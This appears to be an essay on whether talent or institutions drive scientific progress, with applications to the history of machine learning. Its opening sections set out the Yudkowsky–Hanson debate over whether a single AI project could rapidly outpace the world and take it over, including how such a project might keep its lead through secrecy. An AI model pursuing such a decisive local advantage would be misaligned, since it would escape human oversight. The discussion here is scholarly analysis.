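Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has advanced at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies for this, which puts him close to those who think institutions set the pace, but he thinks institutions slow science down and expects a single unified agent to avoid the problem. Bureaucracy probably accounts for only part of the fall in research productivity, though, and a unified agent would still have to deal with ideas getting harder to find.

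Chollet also says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have to use computers of ordinary speed. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast, since they would run smaller experiments and think harder about the results. A simple calculation shows how much this guess assumes. If thinking and waiting happen one after the other, and waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time, then:

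speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000)

A speed-up of 50 requires *w*, the share of time spent waiting, to be about 2 per cent. If it were 20 per cent, progress would be only five times as fast, however quickly the researchers thought. Yudkowsky would say that the share isn't fixed, because clever researchers can find experiments that need less waiting. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements. Even a fivefold speed-up would be enormous and would contradict Chollet's claim.

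The University of Sydney published a more recent version of the bottleneck argument in 2026. A model does not learn permanently while people use it, so making it more intelligent takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. This explains well why each round of improvement takes time, but it doesn't imply that people will always have to start and manage the rounds.

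### Hanson's argument against a local explosion

Hanson thinks machines will eventually be better than people at almost every mental task, and that the economy may then grow much faster. What he doubts is a "local explosion". On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defined this in 2014 as a single machine, built by a project with a tiny share of the world's resources, going within weeks from weaker than one human with ordinary tools to strong enough to take over the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

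1. Intelligence is the ability to do many different mental tasks, and each task draws on many separate modules, such as routines for recognising objects or planning a route.
2. To be much better across the board, a system therefore needs better versions of hundreds or thousands of modules.
3. The rest of the world is already improving such modules and selling access to them.
4. Better software helps people to write better software, but it does so outside the project as well as inside.
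5. So a small project has no way of innovating faster than everyone else combined, and without that it can't overtake them.

Hanson thinks it is as silly to imagine one project inventing superintelligence as to imagine one blacksmith inventing industry. He asks the reader to picture someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith who forges an industry, carries it into the town square and waves it about until everyone bows down. Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places.

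Hanson has some evidence for his argument beyond the blacksmith illustration. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most innovation consists of many small improvements. The record speed of locomotives since about 1800, for instance, rose fairly smoothly, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. A reader of his blog offered the shipping container as a counterexample, because Malcom McLean reorganised world trade by treating the box as the thing to move. But ports had to install new cranes and shipping companies had to agree on standard sizes, so this example fits Hanson's account at least as well.

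Hanson's best historical case comes from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 he could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever outpace the rest of the world by improving its own tools, this one had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thinks the team had the main insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that a large community of users and builders would have supplied. Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools never improved the minds that were designing them. That difference is real, but it means that Engelbart's project, though the best available test of Yudkowsky's theory,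 doesn't quite test it.

### How a project might keep its lead

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that gains would tend to stay with the AI system that made them, because systems of different designs store knowledge in different ways and can't easily use each other's. A system could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system built differently. Hanson replied that this was true of academic prototypes, but that commercial developers settle on common standards because they benefit from sharing. He added that someone who starts from scratch rarely beats a group that pools its improvements.

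This stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the many smaller things it has learned or that people have built into it. Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture depends on a few deep insights. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply that power by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

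Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, made a more economic argument. He considered emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular people's brains. Suppose a project can run a copied engineer for less than an engineer's wage. It can then copy its best worker thousands of times, run the copies faster than humans and set them to improving the emulation software. His model is:

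research done per year = hardware × emulated researchers per unit of hardware

With 100 units of hardware and 10 researchers per unit, the project does 1,000 researcher-years of work each year. An improvement that doubles the number of researchers per unit adds another 1,000. With 10,000 units of hardware, the same improvement adds 100,000. A project that acquires a lot of hardware therefore gains far more from each improvement, and may keep accelerating unless improvements get harder to find too quickly.

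Hanson objected that the project's own workers cost more than they appear to. Suppose an hour of a copied engineer's work costs £20 in computing, but a customer would pay £90 for it. A project that uses that hour for its own research gives up the £90, so its research costs nearly as much as the customer's would. Hanson added that if companies gained such an advantage from supplying themselves at cost, conglomerates would do better than they do.

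This is a good objection when hardware is scarce, because the project then has to choose between renting out an engineer and using one. It is weaker when the project can buy more hardware and do both. Shulman also pointed out that selling the technology could reveal the secret and end the monopoly that made it valuable. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their code private and sell only what it does. But Hanson says that a project that isolates itself to protect its secrets earns less and has less to spend on growing. The economist James Miller noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. So even for a very clever machine, whether a lead lasts depends partly on institutional matters such as patents, lenders, leaks and governments.

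### Slow progress and dispersed progress

Chollet and Hanson both reject the scenario in which one AI leaves the world behind, and so people often treat them as allies. But Chollet claims that progress will be slow, while Hanson claims that it will be dispersed, meaning spread over many projects. Yudkowsky's prediction combines the opposites of both. He expects "a fast, local increase in capability", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The claims can come apart in either direction:

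| | One project far ahead | Many projects advancing together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Yudkowsky's scenario | Hanson's scenario |
| **Slow** | A firm that keeps a monopoly for decades | Chollet's scenario |

Hanson forecasts fast growth. In 2008 he guessed that an economy of emulations might double in size every week to month, compared with about every fifteen years now. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that another shift to faster growth might plausibly follow within a year or two. In 2019 he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which already looks much too long, but that was a forecast of when the change would start. Progress can also be slow and local. Boulton and Watt's patent kept them ahead of rival engine builders for 25 years, and a government could likewise stay ahead with a secret laboratory. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the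 takeoff lasted two years instead of a week, because people have kept secrets for that long.

So an argument for one claim may not support the other. A shortage of chips would slow AI progress but could also concentrate it in whichever company owned the chips. If developers copy one another's ideas quickly, nobody gets far ahead, but the whole field may move faster. Even if progress is spread across many developers, people may not keep up with it. Yudkowsky remarked that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't outrun one another than that they won't outrun humans.

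Speed can still affect how much a lead is worth. If everyone's capability doubles at the same regular interval, the leader's advantage is:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the leader is two months ahead and capability doubles every year, the leader is 12 per cent more capable than its rivals. If capability doubles every month, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 400 times. So Hanson's fast but dispersed world requires rivals to copy improvements more quickly as progress speeds up. AI might help them do this, but regulators, courts and security checks would not necessarily move faster.

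### Where the views part

People who accept all the arithmetic can still disagree about four questions of fact.

1. **How much do exceptional people matter?** If a field slows down badly when it loses its best researchers, a supply of better minds should be worth a lot. If others soon fill the gap, Chollet's comparison with a transistor is closer to the truth.
2. **What has driven AI so far?** Yudkowsky emphasises deep insights, which one clever project could find. Hanson thinks most software innovation follows cheaper hardware and the slow accumulation of good content, which thousands of people supply.
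3. **Do machines need organization as people do?** Machines that can copy what they know may need much less of it, or they may need it for other reasons, such as catching one another's mistakes.
4. **Which delays remain when machines do the research?** Training runs, chip factories, clinical trials and permits all take time now. The speed of an explosion, if there is one, depends on how many of these a more intelligent researcher could shorten or avoid.

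## What happens to science when people or institutions are lost or gained

A field can lose its best people, or its people can stay but lose money, materials or contact with colleagues. Comparing the two kinds of loss helps to separate the effect of minds from the effect of institutions. Deaths, wars and political decisions have sometimes caused such losses, which nobody could ethically arrange. Economists call an event a natural experiment when it affects some researchers but not similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their work.

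Most of these studies compare changes in two groups. Suppose scientists who lost a colleague went from 10 papers a year to 9, while similar scientists who lost nobody went from 10 to 9.8. Judging by the second group, the first would have dropped by 0.2 anyway, so losing the colleague reduced their output by 0.8 papers a year. This estimate is reliable only if the groups are similar enough that their output would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

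### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57, while still doing research. They identified 5,267 medical-school researchers who had coauthored papers with one of these scientists, and matched nearly all of them with researchers of similar age and output whose own eminent coauthor had lived.

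After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5 per cent. The loss built up over three or four years, and the coauthors did not recover. Each star had 47 such coauthors on average, so an 8 per cent loss equals the entire output of nearly four of them, in addition to the star's own.

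The loss of the star's ideas seems to explain the fall in coauthors' output better than the loss of access to money and contacts. Coauthors did not lose more output when the star had ties to the grant committees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But the quarter of coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost roughly another tenth of their output. The end of joint projects can't explain much of the fall either, because the typical coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, and none for nine years. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out every kind of favour, such as influence over journal editors.

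So the loss of one person can slow many others, but the field as a whole may not slow down, because people who never worked with the star might take over. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested whether this happens by studying the deaths of 452 stars, some after long illnesses. Using software that groups papers by topic, they defined 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars lived.

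Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by about 5 per cent, although a rise that small could be due to chance. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most cited 1 per cent of the literature rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

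Most of the growth came from outsiders to the subfield, not from the star's old competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on ideas from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their control over money or journals to keep them out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After a star's death, however, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's collaborators could limit access to grants or publication.

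The results suggest that other people can fill the gap left by one biomedical star within about five years, and that they take the subfield in a somewhat different direction. That fits the evidence from multiple discovery that prominent problems attract many able people. The subfield's gain doesn't show that science as a whole does better without its stars. The totals leave out the star's own papers, including the ones the star would have gone on to write, and the newcomers would presumably have done something useful in another field if the star had lived. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending the result to pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or to particle physics, where a few huge teams make up the whole field.

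### Scientists or their buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others none, and the bombing was similarly uneven. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these differences to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings.

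When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one department and the average. When it lost 10 per cent of its buildings, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The dismissals still reduced output in the long run, after the effect of the bombing had worn off. Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists was far more damaging than dismissing other scientists.

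Waldinger compares scientists with the rooms and equipment they used, so his result does not clearly show that people matter more than institutions. A bombed department still had its professorships, its students and its right to award degrees, and it belonged to a university that could organize the rebuilding. The result does show that an institution can replace a lecture hall much more easily than it can replace a scientist. The departments that lost people also kept their roles and rules, but these were not enough to restore their research.

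Unlike the American subfields, German departments did not recover, partly because a department has a limited number of posts and has to persuade people to take them, whereas anyone qualified can move into a subfield. Good scientists also attract good recruits, so a department that loses several at once may struggle to hire good replacements for decades. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain and the United States, so the world lost less than Germany did.

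The sizes of the two effects also reflect the period, because much of the physics and nearly all of the mathematics of the 1930s needed little equipment. If a bomb destroyed a particle accelerator today, the output of the physicists who used it would fall by much more than 0.05 standard deviations.

### Talent that never reaches research

Deaths and dismissals remove people who already have careers in science. Other people might have had such careers but never started, and they are hard to count without a measure of ability that comes before success. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used the International Mathematical Olympiad as such a measure. In this yearly contest, teenagers attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule traced the later careers of all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000.

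Scores predicted later achievement well, even among these exceptional teenagers. Each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics papers and 4.3 per cent more citations. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in the subject, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. The Fields Medal comparison rests on very few people, since only about 0.2 per cent of contestants won one, but the general pattern is strong. Scores reflect practice as well as natural ability, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate the two.

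Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from different countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries later wrote 34 per cent fewer papers than those from high-income countries, and their work received 56 per cent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. Among medallists, the researchers found no sign that people from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or prominent industry jobs instead.

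These results allow a rough exchange rate between talent and circumstances. If a point is worth 2.6 per cent more papers, a contestant from a low-income country needs about 13 extra points to make up a 34 per cent deficit:

34 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 13 points

The citation figures also give about 13 (56 divided by 4.3). The average contestant scored only 16, so it takes a great deal of talent to make up for a poor start.

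The calculation assumes that equal scores mean equal talent, and they may not. Contestants from poorer countries might train harder for the Olympiad, or enter it mainly to get into a good university and then a well-paid job. Rich countries usually have better training camps, which would bias the comparison the other way. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of the gap comes from worse universities, lack of money or different preferences. They estimate that the contestants as a group would have produced 10 per cent more papers and 17 per cent more citations if those from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as those from rich ones. The estimate leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but supplied 48 per cent of the contestants.

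A later experiment comes closer to testing what an institution adds. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, or independent study with equivalent materials. Any difference therefore had to come from the course's teaching and structure. Assignment to the course raised exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 for students who participated fully. Engagement varied widely, and they could predict very little of that variation from what they knew about the students beforehand.

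An average gain of 0.16 is modest, and doing better on an exam is very different from making a discovery. But the gap between 0.16 and 0.66 matters for anyone who wants to expand access, because offering a course does much less than getting students to use it. A teacher at the school may be better at getting them to do so. Calaway found that when a capable mathematics mentor arrives at a school, exceptional students become easier to spot and they develop further.

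The gap between backgrounds is larger among inventors than among Olympiad contestants. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Bell and colleagues found that differences in ability, as measured by test scores in early childhood, accounted for relatively little of this gap.

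Exposure to invention during childhood seems to explain more. Children who grew up around inventors in one technology were more likely to patent in it themselves, and girls were influenced by women inventors in particular. A good school would presumably help boys as well as girls, and in every technology, so Bell and colleagues think role models or personal contacts are the more likely cause. That is closer to the cultural explanation than to the institutional one, because a child can pick up an interest from a neighbour without joining an institution.

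Women and people from poor families are just as scarce among high-impact inventors as among inventors generally. If the missing inventors would have been mediocre, these groups should be better represented among high-impact inventors, because only their best members would have got through. Bell and colleagues conclude that there are many "lost Einsteins". However, early tests are a crude measure of inventive ability, and plenty of knowledge never appears in a patent.

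Agarwal and Gaule point out that the tenfold gap covers all American children, while Olympiad contestants have already overcome many obstacles. Most of the talent that science loses is probably lost before anyone measures it.

### New colleges and wartime contracts

American states often considered several places for a new college before choosing one. *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?* (Andrews 2023) compares the chosen counties with the runners-up and finds that a new college led to 62 percent more patents a year in its county. Only 12 percent of the patents came from the college's own graduates or staff, so the result is weaker support for the institutional view than the increase alone suggests.

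The rest might have come from local people who learned from the college, but Andrews concludes that colleges may increase local invention mainly by increasing the population, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the work. Some of the runner-up towns got a state capital, an insane asylum or a penitentiary instead, and they did nearly as well as the college towns. An asylum, like a college, brings jobs and residents. Andrews's conclusion fits the experiments in which larger groups came up with more innovations, although the people in those groups were working on the same task and most residents of a prison town were not.

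A college may still add more to knowledge than a prison does, in ways that Andrews's figures miss. If a graduate moved to Chicago and invented something there, the invention would be counted in Chicago. Published science that anyone could use would not show up as a local advantage. The study also doesn't show how much of the local gain was invention that would otherwise have happened in another county. It does show that a local rise in patents around a new university is poor evidence of an effect specific to universities.

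Research money with a definite purpose had a more distinctive effect. During the Second World War, the United States set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. It spent about $7.4 billion in present-day dollars, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020).

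Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, compared places and technologies that received more of this money with those that received less. The contracts started clusters of invention that lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the office had closed. They also brought new high-technology firms and jobs. American invention as a whole shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had funded. Gross and Sampat think the clusters lasted because firms and skilled people benefit from being near one another.

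Places that gathered scientists stayed strong, which looks like the reverse of Waldinger's finding that departments that lost their scientists stayed weak. In both cases, a temporary shock had lasting effects. The American result needs some caution, because officials in a hurry would naturally have given contracts to laboratories that were already promising, and some of the growth may have moved from places that got less money. The shift in what people invented is harder to explain away because it appears in the national figures, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the pace of invention changed.

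### Access to other people's work

Brock and Freeze put their hot-spring bacterium in a public collection, and a company later used its enzyme to copy DNA. If they had kept the bacterium in their own freezer, the company might never have found it, or might have received a mislabelled sample. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied collections of this kind, called biological resource centres, which MIT News describes as "living libraries" for life scientists. These centres store cells and microbes, certify what they are, and supply them to other laboratories.

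Scientists may deposit their most important materials in these centres, so papers about those materials might attract attention for that reason alone. Furman and Stern therefore studied materials that moved from one institution to another for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. They compared the change in later research on these materials with the change for similar research whose materials had not moved. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011) reports that effective institutions of this kind amplify the impact of individual discoveries on later research.

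The transfer changed neither the discoveries nor the scientists who made them, so it offers one of the cleanest comparisons of institutions available. Furman and Stern (2007) argued in *A Penny for your Quotes?*, an early presentation of the work, that researchers have to reinvent existing knowledge if they lack reasonably cheap access to it. Their measure can't show how much of the extra research was new activity, though, since some scientists may have switched from one cell line to another that was easier to get.

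After the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries largely stopped exchanging research with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners, and a boycott of the defeated side's scientists kept them apart after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), used this break to measure how much scientists depend on the best recent work. This is normally difficult because, as they explain in VoxEU, highly productive scientists tend to cite one another, so a scientist's citations of excellent papers may only reflect personal connections.

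One study compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to much more of the research it had been reading. Its productivity fell relative to the second group's. Its scientists introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents, so the damage extended to technology.

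The quality of the missing work mattered. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research suffered twice the decline of those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Schwarz and his coauthors found that the most prolific scientists lost the most output in absolute terms, so ability evidently could not make up for the missing journals.

Fields that depended on foreign work may have differed in other ways, such as how many of their scientists the army took, although conscription is unlikely to explain the difference between the top 1 per cent and the top 3 per cent. The study can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of the foreign minds they gave access to. A French chemist who stopped receiving a German journal lost both the institution and the ideas of the chemists who wrote in it.

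### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The United States government has recently caused another such shock. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) reports that NIH ended 2,291 research grants and froze another 1,534 partway through between February and August 2025. The terminations removed roughly $2.5 billion. In April 2026, the government dismissed the whole board that oversees the National Science Foundation, whose grantmaking had already slowed drastically, according to *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* (2026), a critical account by the Brennan Center, a policy institute.

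The figures for terminated grants come from *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, 2026), which found that the cuts reached every region and type of institution but fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers, from graduate students to assistant professors. The data can't yet show how the cuts have affected research. Oliveira told Fierce Biotech, in *NIH grant cuts hit women, early-career scientists the hardest*, that he planned to study the long-term effects next.

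So far the evidence consists of individual cases. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes a May 2026 visit to the empty laboratory of Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard. He estimated that the loss of funding had set his work back by ten years, and he did not expect to recover. He wanted a younger scientist to take over the space, but the university had frozen hiring.

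If Waldinger's result carries over, laboratories that kept their people through the cuts should recover fairly soon after the money returns, while those that lost people should take longer. In the studies of star scientists' deaths, newcomers filled the gap, but a hiring freeze and a shortage of grants would keep newcomers out. The loss of graduate students may not show up in publications for years, because they have not yet published much. This evidence does not show how large the damage will be, and some grants that end early may have been paying for work that would have led nowhere.

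### Where talent and institutions multiply each other

These studies provide very little evidence about whether scientists or institutions are necessary for scientific progress. No country in them lost all of its scientists or all of its institutions, and the effect of losing 10 per cent of either is a poor guide to the effect of losing them all.

These studies are much more informative about sources of variation, and each side is right about a different comparison. Ability explains a good deal of who contributes most to mathematics among Olympiad contestants from the same country, but country also matters among contestants with the same score. The dismissals explain some of the later differences between German departments, as wartime contracts do for American technology clusters. Lewontin's warning applies to all of these findings. If every country offered gifted teenagers the same education,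 ability would explain more of the remaining variation, even though nobody would have become more able.

What most limits science differs from case to case. A gifted sixteen-year-old in a poor country seems to lack opportunity more than talent. A German department in 1950 could get new buildings but not scientists as good as those it had lost. In some biomedical subfields, many able outsiders stayed away until the leading figure died. Most of these studies compare one group with another, so they can miss anything that would speed up every group at once, such as better journals. They can also count research as a gain when it only moved from one place to another.

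The evidence does show that talent and institutions are complements, meaning that having more of one makes an increase in the other worth more. If they were substitutes, it would make the increase worth less. A contestant from a rich country who would be expected to write 10 papers would be expected to write about 12.9 with ten more points, at 2.6 per cent per point, a gain of 2.9. Someone with the same original score from a low-income country, where opportunities are worse, would be expected to write 6.6 papers. Ten more points would raise that to about 8.5, a gain of 1.9, which is about a third less for the same extra talent.

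That example can't prove that the two multiply, because Agarwal and Gaule's equations measure effects in percentages, which assumes multiplication. The other studies give independent support. The most productive scientists lost the most output because of the war, as one would expect if ability multiplies the value of access to good research. Public collections made the same discoveries more useful to later researchers. The combinatorics course greatly helped students who put in the effort, but its average effect was much smaller. In each case an institution gave able people something to work with, and would have achieved little without them.

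Researchers and institutions seem to be replaceable mainly by others of the same kind. One biomedical researcher can take over from another, a new laboratory can replace a bombed one, and a penitentiary could nearly replace a college in raising a county's patent count. It is much harder for talent to replace an institution. Thirteen extra Olympiad points would make up for the disadvantage of coming from a low-income country, but few contestants could score that much higher. It is also hard for an institution to replace talent, as happened in the German departments that kept their posts after losing their scientists.

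Even the ease of replacing a star scientist depends on institutions. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so when a leading scientist died, other people usually had the training and equipment to work on the same problems. Universities had trained them, and grants paid many of their salaries. In a subject with five specialists and no money to hire a sixth, the death of the best one could stop the work for a generation.

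## Why machine learning advanced when it did

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and nearly all leading AI systems now are neural networks. Researchers had most of the ideas they needed by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not dominate the field until after 2012. Ideas, people, hardware and money arrived at different times, so it is easier than usual to see which was in short supply. It is harder to know how long each advance would have taken without a particular person or institution. The best guide is how close the next person or group was to making the same advance, but it gives only a rough estimate.

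### Backpropagation

Backpropagation trains a network by passing its errors backwards through the layers. For example, a simple network might multiply its input by one weight and the result by a second. If the input is 1 and the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1.

1. The second weight multiplied a signal of 2, so its correction is 1 × 2 = 2.
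2. Passing the error back through the second weight turns it into 1 × 3 = 3.
3. The first weight multiplied an input of 1, so its correction is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Subtracting a hundredth of each correction changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to about 5.87.

One backward pass computes the correction for every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. But the units have to respond smoothly, because if a unit is simply on or off, there is no way to tell which direction to adjust its weights.

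Control engineers had a method closely related to backpropagation in the 1950s, according to *Backstory of backpropagation*. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, and Paul Werbos worked it out for neural networks at Harvard around 1971. The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982. *Who invented backpropagation?* also lists publications by David Parker and Yann LeCun in 1985, a year before Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it.

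Werbos's thesis committee doubted that the method would work, and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He asked the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for support, but Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron either fires or doesn't. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method to forecast politics.

Individual researchers were also an obstacle, along with a committee. When Rumelhart explained backpropagation to Hinton in 1982, Hinton told him why he thought it would fail and spent more than a year on a rival method. When Hinton returned to backpropagation, none of his ten students would program it, so he did it himself over a weekend.

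If Rumelhart had not developed backpropagation, LeCun's or Parker's version would probably have caught on within one to three years. The method might have caught on a decade earlier if Paul Werbos's Harvard committee had been more receptive, but Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it anyway.

The history of backpropagation fits the general argument from multiple discovery less well than the list of its discoverers suggests. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single-layer networks in the early 1960s using much the same principle. They then tried for years to train two layers, but failed because their units were either on or off. The ingredients were available for about twenty years before neural network researchers combined them, so a discovery isn't necessarily imminent once its ingredients exist. *Backstory of backpropagation* suggests that the most likely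 reason for the delay was bad luck, followed by the mistaken picture of neurons that Minsky repeated to Werbos.

### Funding cuts and the group that carried on

In the 1960s the Science Research Council, a British public funder, helped pay for a department of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. By the early 1970s the council worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an assessment, partly because he was an outsider, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains. His critical report appeared in 1973, and people have often blamed it for the loss of funding that followed.

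Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council had steered this supposedly independent report from the start. Lighthill later wrote that the reorganization after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. In 1982, two advisers were still recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the cuts set British AI back by most of a decade.

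The cuts probably delayed neural networks worldwide by very little. Most AI researchers at the time wrote rules by hand, and the largest groups were American. Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report came out. He struggled to find a job in Britain afterwards and went to California, where he worked with Rumelhart, and this move may even have helped the field.

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other methods did as well or better on the small datasets and slow computers available. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds groups of researchers across several universities. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme under Hinton that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme didn't cost much, but it let people who still believed in neural networks meet regularly and train students.

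A small grant can matter a lot when there are few other funders. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland kept working on neural networks without CIFAR, and LeCun had built networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten cheques, so losing CIFAR might have delayed the field by a year or two. Hinton has the strongest claim of any individual to having sped up the field, since he helped popularize backpropagation, led the Canadian group and supervised the 2012 breakthrough. But others were close behind him each time, so losing him might have delayed the field by two or three years.

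### Chips built for games

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but it was never built, partly because he had trouble making precise enough components. Others rediscovered his main ideas a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

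Neural networks had a similar problem. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a computer can do much faster if it does many of the calculations at once. But ordinary processors moved data through a single narrow channel. Several groups designed special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but too few people wanted to buy them. Even in 2019, developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years.

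Video games created a market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same simple arithmetic on many parts of an image at once. In the 2000s, researchers started using them to train neural networks. Hooker compares two projects that solved the same image-recognition task. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another team needed only two such cores and four GPUs.

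Nobody in AI research planned the mass market for graphics cards. If people hadn't bought millions of them to play games, the breakthrough in neural networks could easily have come five years later, a longer delay than the loss of any one researcher would have caused. Google trained a neural network on 16,000 CPU cores, so a rich company could have made progress without graphics cards, but few universities could have afforded to.

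Suitable machines are not enough for an approach to succeed, however. Several of the specialized computers of the 1980s suited AI based on handwritten rules, and that approach still lost. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For example, capsule networks, a newer design for recognizing images, run badly on GPUs, but they may also be a worse design.

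*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing software that creates a market for new kinds of chip. Since neural networks became profitable, companies have designed chips specifically for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock the field into today's designs even if others would be better in the long run.

### The 2012 result

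Networks with many weights also need many examples to learn from. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues paid online workers to label millions of photographs and released the resulting dataset, ImageNet, in 2009. A yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories began in 2010.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. They had trained it with backpropagation on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for about a week, using two graphics cards made for games. With five guesses allowed per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

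Other researchers were close to the same result. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland had won image-recognition contests in 2011 with deep networks trained on GPUs. Speech researchers at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had already found that deep networks beat their older methods. Without the AlexNet team, the turning point would probably have come about a year later. Li may have been harder to replace, because most of her colleagues were trying to improve algorithms instead of collecting more pictures. Without her, a two-year delay in computer vision seems plausible, though the success in speech would have drawn attention to neural networks anyway.

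### The period of large firms

Google bought the AlexNet team's start-up in 2013, and large companies soon took over much of the field. In 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. The previous leading design, the LSTM, read a text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits GPUs very well. It is therefore another example of Hooker's hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware.

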